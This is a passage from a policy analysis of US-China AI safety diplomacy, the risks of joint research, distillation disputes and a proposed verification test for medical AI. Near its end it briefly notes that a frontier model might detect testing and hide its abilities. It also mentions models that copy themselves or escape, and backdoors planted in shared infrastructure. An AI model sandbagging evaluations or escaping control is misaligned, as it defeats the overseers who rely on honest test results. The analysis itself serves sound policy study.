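Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. The declaration they issued, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. It set no date for that dialogue, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

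| Step | What seems to have prepared it | Role of joint civilian projects |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | A package of agreements between the leaders | None known |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Policies each side already held, perhaps expert talks | None known |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Alarm over Mythos, a truce in the trade war | None known |
| Dialogue and channel, September 2026 | The trade talks, fear of incidents | None known |
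| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | The September agreement, a third summit in one year | None known |

No low-risk project is known to have helped prepare the current talks, but one may have. For example, an official who once worked on a joint flu project may have argued for the talks in a meeting that nobody has described. Still, the governments have been quite open about their other reasons for the talks, and they would lose nothing by crediting a popular health program.

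### The unofficial dialogues

Track II talks are more likely to have helped. Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI and security since 2019. In 2023, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, months before Biden and Xi agreed to official talks.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists, began in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI development. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai.

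The Beijing meeting came two months before the official talks in Geneva and dealt with the same dangers. Some of the participants also had connections to the Chinese government. Fu Ying had been a vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired a national committee of experts on AI governance. Velikhov's career suggests that such connections matter a good deal, because he could take an idea from a scientific meeting straight to Gorbachev.

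The governments' actions show no trace of the scientists' influence. Neither the Chinese list of September 2026 nor the reported American terms contains a red line on self-copying or anything like it. They set up a channel for incidents, an idea governments already knew from the Cold War. The scientists may have led Chinese officials to take loss of control more seriously than they had in Geneva, but Mythos could have had the same effect within a week.

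Ordinary science did contribute something to these meetings. Andrew Yao, one of the leading Chinese participants, taught at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004, and many other participants knew each other's research before they discussed safety together. This is about the best evidence in the American–Chinese record that harmless academic work made talks about dangerous AI easier. But these ties came from decades of university life among people who study AI itself, and a government program on irrigation would bring together different people.

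### Testing models together, without China

A group of friendly governments has gone beyond talks by forming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

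The members run joint tests, in which several institutes put the same questions to the same model and compare scores. In the first, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Llama 3.1, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They checked its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to make things up. Small differences in how they set up the tests changed the results.

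That finding would matter a great deal to rivals. If Chinese and American testers got different scores for the same dangerous ability, each might suspect the other of cheating even if the cause was only a software setting.

A second exercise covered two models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, although no Chinese institute belonged to the network. A third, in 2025, looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks involving AI agents. The subjects grew more dangerous, but the task stayed the same. This is close to the schedule that worked best in the Beijing laboratory game, where players raised the stakes gradually without changing the task.

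The network's membership suggests that political alignment mattered far more to its creation than earlier civilian cooperation did. Every founding member was an American ally or a close security partner. One of them, Kenya, became a major non-NATO ally of the United States five months before the network met, and it has done far less joint AI research with Americans than China has. If shared science were enough, China, the Americans' most frequent partner in AI research, should have been among the first to join.

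The AI safety institutes also grew out of concern about frontier AI. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and governments agreed at the Seoul summit to connect them. These steps did not require an earlier joint project in health care or agriculture, but countries that already trust each other may not need one.

China set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. So far, when one country has tested the other's models, it has mostly done so as part of their competition. In September 2025 the American institute tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's help and announced that they lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The report may have been accurate, but it probably didn't make Chinese officials more willing to take part in joint tests.

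### What analysts advise now

Several American proposals would keep the dialogue small. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to exchange technical information, with no negotiation over limits until some trust has returned. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, would also start by sharing non-sensitive technical information. Samm Sacks of New America told ThePrint that the two sides could share what they observe and monitor incidents together.

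This is sensible advice for a first year, but the most useful information is often sensitive. A good test of whether a model can break into power stations also reveals what such a model would need to do. Ding found the same problem with coded locks for nuclear weapons.

In July 2026, Carnegie proposed that the United States and China work on safety in parallel. Each government could then make its own models safer without first having to believe the other's promises, and doing so might also reassure the other side. Scott Singer, who co-directs Carnegie's work on AI in China, told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. An American law would address that concern better than a joint project could, but Trump's opposition to strong regulation makes such a law unlikely for now. Parallel measures also give neither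 side a way to verify what the other has done.

The Center for American Progress would rely on self-interest, specifically a shared fear of losing control of AI, instead of trust. The events of 2026 partly support this. Fear quickly brought a reluctant American government into talks, but it has not yet led either government to accept a limit, perhaps because a government can fear falling behind even more than it fears the technology. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

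McGuire, who doubts Beijing's good faith, would keep the dialogue narrow and limit China's AI development through export controls. One objection is that such pressure will drive China away, as it arguably helped to do after Geneva. But the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on November 16, and three days later Xi still called for more communication on AI safety. Pressure did not stop the conversation in this case, but it might still deter China from larger concessions, such as admitting foreign testers.

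Chinese scholars tend to link AI safety to the wider US-China relationship. Fudan University welcomed the May summit for placing AI in a "more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", under the leaders' broader plan for stable relations. Chen describes a similar view in Beijing, that the main obstacle is an American wish to widen the gap between the two countries. Sun's pilot projects fit this view because they would show Chinese officials that Washington accepts some Chinese progress in AI. Beijing may value that more than the agricultural results.

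On that reading, the projects would be a concession from Washington to make a safety agreement more attractive. Bargaining of this kind worked in the 1970s, when Americans offered science to a China that badly wanted it. But China now wants advanced chips far more than help with flood forecasts, and chips are what Washington is least willing to offer.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology recommend a more modest step, talking regularly. The paper, published on September 25, noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House announced the dialogue. Neither government has confirmed that the second meeting, promised for November, took place, so it is unclear whether the talks have become regular.

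## What does AI cooperation with a rival cost, and which projects limit the cost?

An AI application is low-risk if its failure would do little harm, but a partner could still learn something sensitive by helping to build it. A wrong flood forecast does only local harm, for example, yet the computers that produced it could train almost any AI model. A joint project can also bring its participants under suspicion and take up the time of officials who may have more urgent things to negotiate.

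### What would pass to a partner

Weather forecasting has long had military uses. CSIS's *Weather Research and Missile Defense* quotes Eisenhower's remark that the D-Day landings succeeded because he had better meteorologists than the Germans. Forecasts of "space weather", disturbances around the earth caused by the sun, help protect satellites and radar. The National Center for Atmospheric Research, a civilian American laboratory, gives military planners forecasts up to six months ahead. UCAR's *NSF NCAR provides critical guidance to U.S. military planners* mentions predicting the movement of toxic plumes as another use.

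Even so, a joint AI project on typhoons could avoid most of this. The partners could train their model on ERA5, a free weather record that Huawei and Google have both used, so neither would gain any data. Methods are more sensitive. The U.S. Air Force's *AI/ML for Earth System observations, data assimilation, predictions and services* (2024) describes one early success, a program that produces synthetic weather radar images for the whole globe. A better method for producing these images would help both bomber crews and fishermen. Readings from military sensors would be more sensitive still, but a typhoon project would not need them.

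In health, a program that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays has hardly any military use and would not help anyone build a frontier model. The X-rays are private, and hospitals would normally keep them in their own country. A project on epidemics could start out just as harmless, with counts of fever cases, but it would no longer be low-risk if researchers went on to ask a general-purpose model which mutations would make a virus spread faster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models already outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of skills that could help someone misuse biology or chemistry.

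Crop monitoring relies on satellite images. Free images with a resolution of about ten meters are sharp enough to tell crops apart but too coarse to show a truck. Sharper images show military bases as well as fields, and a program that detects small changes in them could pick out new missile silos. Harvest estimates can be sensitive too. In 1972 the Soviet Union bought huge amounts of American grain cheaply before Americans understood how bad the Soviet harvest was.

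Computing power is the hardest thing to share safely in any of these fields, because a chip bought for crop monitoring can also help train a frontier model. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* cites evidence that the Chinese military is seeking advanced American-designed chips and already uses Chinese language models trained on American chips. A similar problem arose in 1972, when the American defense secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling China a ground station for civilian satellites because it would improve military communications. Partners can mostly avoid this problem by using their own computers and exchanging only results.

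Judging what skilled people will take with them is much harder. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a Chinese AI company. In 2015, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, a team at the laboratory introduced "residual" networks, which made it practical to train much deeper networks. The team was working on image recognition, which looked harmless, but today's frontier models use the same technique. An official who reviewed the project in 2014 could not have known that. However, the team published its work, so American companies gained as much from it as Chinese ones did.

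### Which safety research leaks least?

Bucknall and colleagues examined joint research on AI safety, rather than on weather or farming. They considered four risks: the research might make frontier AI more capable everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They then judged how far each risk applied to four areas of research.

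| Area | Makes frontier AI more capable | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

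Protocols are written procedures, such as a rule for what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They limit the risks of cooperation best because negotiators mostly write down what everyone already knows. Governments sometimes use standard-setting to favor their own companies, but this is more a commercial risk than a security one.

Infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software, ranks as the riskiest area for cooperation. A partner could plant a backdoor in a computing cluster meant for safety research, or use the cluster to build something harmful. But a partner would be easier to catch misusing shared machines than doing harmful work on its own.

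Evaluations test what a model can do. To find its most dangerous capability, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the methods they use can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Testing whether a model could help make a nuclear weapon also requires knowledge that governments keep secret, unlike testing whether it makes false statements.

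Research on verification does better because an inspector usually checks a claim the other side has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so the host knew in advance how much a flight could reveal. Engineers could limit a device for inspecting data centers in a similar way, but they might need to know a lot about the host's chips to design it.

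The worry about hidden flaws is realistic. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had hidden a weakness in an international standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption. Outside cryptographers had spotted the possible backdoor six years earlier because the design was public. Their discovery supports Bucknall and colleagues' recommendation to develop verification tools in the open and pay people to find flaws in them.

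The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements, and the paper deliberately leaves out the benefits of each kind of work. That omission matters most for protocols, which give little away partly because they change little. A written rule about dangerous models doesn't stop anyone from building one. Verification research gives away slightly more but could make an agreement on limits possible, so it seems the better choice.

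### Safety methods that also raise capability

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, is more cautious about technical work of any kind. It gives three examples of safety methods that could also make a rival's AI more capable.

Three kinds of AI safety work could also help a rival. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. The same method can teach a model to respect freedom or to repeat Communist Party ideology. The second is testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, since a developer could train a model to pass the test. The third is interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Its main purpose is to show that a model is safe, but in a few cases its discoveries have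 inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to a country that cannot buy enough chips.

Better safety can also encourage people to take more risks. When American officials considered sharing coded locks with Pakistan, they feared that better control over its nuclear weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep more of them ready to fire. RAND researchers have a similar concern that a more reliable AI model is more likely to be used in a weapon or a power station, where its remaining faults matter more.

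RAND accepts that there is some truth in the objection that China's researchers are very good and will discover these things anyway, but says that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress speeds up. A few months would be a large part of the current gap. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models, a field in which Chinese companies are strong, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

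The reply still holds for anything already published. Researchers published the basic method of learning from human feedback in 2017, so an American who explained it to a Chinese colleague today would give nothing away. RAND's argument applies to unpublished refinements, which companies wouldn't want to discuss with their American competitors either.

RAND would prefer that the United States and China discuss red lines, risk management procedures, and incident reporting. A report that a model got into a hospital's records must include what happened and how serious it was, but it doesn't need to include how the model was trained. The United States might learn more than China from these discussions. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations already required some kind of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to do it.

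RAND argues that early contact may also help later, because experts who know each other can cooperate more easily when something goes wrong. It credits earlier contact between Washington and Moscow for the sharing of American coded locks in the 1960s. This example is doubtful because Ding found that technical ties between the two countries were weak at the time. Russia in the 1990s is a much better example.

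RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols and incident reporting. They differ mainly on verification, which RAND's advice to avoid technical matters would largely rule out. A government that followed that advice for long would be safe from leaks but have no tested way to check a frontier safety agreement.

Some technical discussion between the two sides is already going on. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a meeting in May 2026. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Bengio and colleagues say that agreeing on priorities, and sharing much of what researchers learn, often puts participants at little or no competitive disadvantage. This is more plausible for agreeing on priorities than for sharing findings. Companies can agree that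 they need better tests for cyberattacks without showing each other the tests they have, and Bengio and colleagues make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

### The dispute over distillation

China and the United States are quarreling over distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This kind of leak requires no joint project. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and having another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve a model made by Alibaba.

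That account comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common worldwide and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive question could be put to repeated use. This helps most when computing power is scarce.

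The accusations grew more serious during 2026. Early in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic said that Chinese companies had distilled their models on a large scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House accused China in April of doing so on an "industrial" scale. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

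China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the American agencies had provided no evidence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. These details are more than a bare accusation, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

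Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work disagreed, and said that engineering, data and better algorithms had also contributed. The papers that Reuters found prove that Chinese researchers use distillation, which they had said openly, but don't show how far behind Chinese models would be without it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, which is somewhat at odds with the general alarm.

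Refusing to work with China on storm forecasting or reading X-rays would not stop distillation, which requires only an account and a list of questions. But the dispute makes some joint projects harder to defend. If Chinese researchers test an American model for safety, they will send it thousands of questions and keep the answers, which looks just like distillation. American companies would have a reason to refuse, or to allow only tests too limited to be very useful.

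### Suspicion and lost time

People who take part in joint projects can suffer personally for it. The Cox Report of 1999 turned an approved exchange between weapons laboratories into a scandal, and spy cases have begun to appear in AI as well. Axios notes that in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Although such a case has nothing to do with joint research, it makes employers nervous about anyone with Chinese colleagues.

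Careful researchers already check their partners against sanctions lists and their subjects against lists of controlled exports. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks consider how a particular technology works. They add that precautions that seemed adequate when a subject looked harmless may later seem inadequate. A researcher who followed the rules in 2026 could still come under suspicion in 2030. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing what participants may share before a project starts.

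Joint projects could also become targets in a wider dispute. A proposal in Just Security calls for the American government to respond to distillation with phased legal measures. If Beijing then retaliated, as it has promised to, it could easily close a shared laboratory.

How much of officials' time cooperation takes is harder to estimate, and nobody seems to have tried. Their agenda is already crowded. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two governments held their September talks on AI during trade consultations. Distillation has also taken up time. American officials raised it with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July, and the Chinese said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. If the same few people also had to negotiate a flood forecasting project, they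 would have less time to decide which incidents to report through the new channel.

The two governments could leave the forecasting to their weather agencies, as they once left smallpox to mid-level health officials. That would require almost nothing of senior diplomats, but the people who negotiate about frontier AI would not take part.

### Projects between the harmless and the dangerous

Some projects reveal little to a rival and are still directly useful in a frontier safety agreement. Agreeing on a shared vocabulary probably reveals the least. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an "AI incident", so that each country can understand the other's reports. The two governments would then start reporting incidents to each other, once they had agreed on rules for the new channel. They should leave some details out of the reports, because a full account of how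 a model escaped would show a rival how to attack the same system.

Bengio and colleagues describe two areas where both countries have an interest and neither would give up much. One is screening orders for artificial DNA, so that a terrorist can't buy the parts of a dangerous virus from a laboratory in a country that doesn't check. The other is keeping images of child sexual abuse out of the data developers use to train models. The science there is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is that companies haven't agreed on standards or adopted them. A joint standard would be worth having even if it led to nothing else, though it would apply to frontier models from the start.

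Joint work on verification tools has greater downsides but also greater benefits. Partners could develop ways to measure how much computing a data center has used, or to confirm that a developer protects its model files properly without revealing the files. Some designs work with any type of chip, so the data center's host would not have to explain its hardware.

Testing methods for medical AI fall somewhere in the middle. Suppose the United States and China each have a program for finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and each says its program catches 95% of cases. They agree to test each other's programs.

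Their doctors first agree on what counts as a case of tuberculosis, for instance one that a laboratory test later confirmed. Each developer then hands over a digital fingerprint of its program, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file but reveals nothing about its contents. After that, each country chooses 1,000 X-rays from its own hospitals, half of them from patients with the disease. This order prevents either developer from adjusting its program to suit the X-rays.

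The test takes place in a third country, say Singapore, on a computer with no outside connection. Engineers from both sides have already read the testing software. The computer checks each fingerprint, runs the program on the other country's X-rays and prints two numbers: how many cases the program caught and how many healthy people it wrongly flagged. Then the engineers destroy the drives together.

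Both sides therefore share their definitions, the testing software and the final scores, but withhold the X-rays, the programs and the answers to individual X-rays. The answers matter because a rival could train its own program on them, and 5,000 were enough to be useful in Shanghai. A thousand answers about tuberculosis would help a rival very little, but the answers from a test of a frontier model might help a lot, so it makes sense to practice withholding them.

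Suppose the Chinese program catches only 450 of the 500 American cases, or 90%. A program that caught 95% would find about 475 and would almost never find as few as 450 by chance. The Chinese developer may have exaggerated, or the program may do worse on American X-rays because American hospitals use different machines or find the disease earlier, when it is harder to see. The two sides can check by running the program on a new set of Chinese X-rays under the same conditions. If it catches 95% of those cases, the claim was honest and the program doesn't work as well abroad.

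Each country would learn how well the other's program works on its own patients, which is useful to its hospitals. It would also learn how the other side behaves when a result is embarrassing, and whether the other side's officials let engineers and equipment travel on time. As with other harmless projects, this would reveal little about whether the other government intends to keep a treaty on frontier AI. But the engineers would have investigated and explained one suspicious result together.

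Two difficulties would remain with a frontier model. First, it might detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which a tuberculosis program cannot do. Bengio and colleagues list this among the problems that researchers still have to solve. Second, no company is likely to send its most valuable model to Singapore, even encrypted. The visitors would have to bring their questions to the developer's data center and run them on a machine that the developer controls. To trust the score, they would need one of the verification tools that the two countries have not yet built together.
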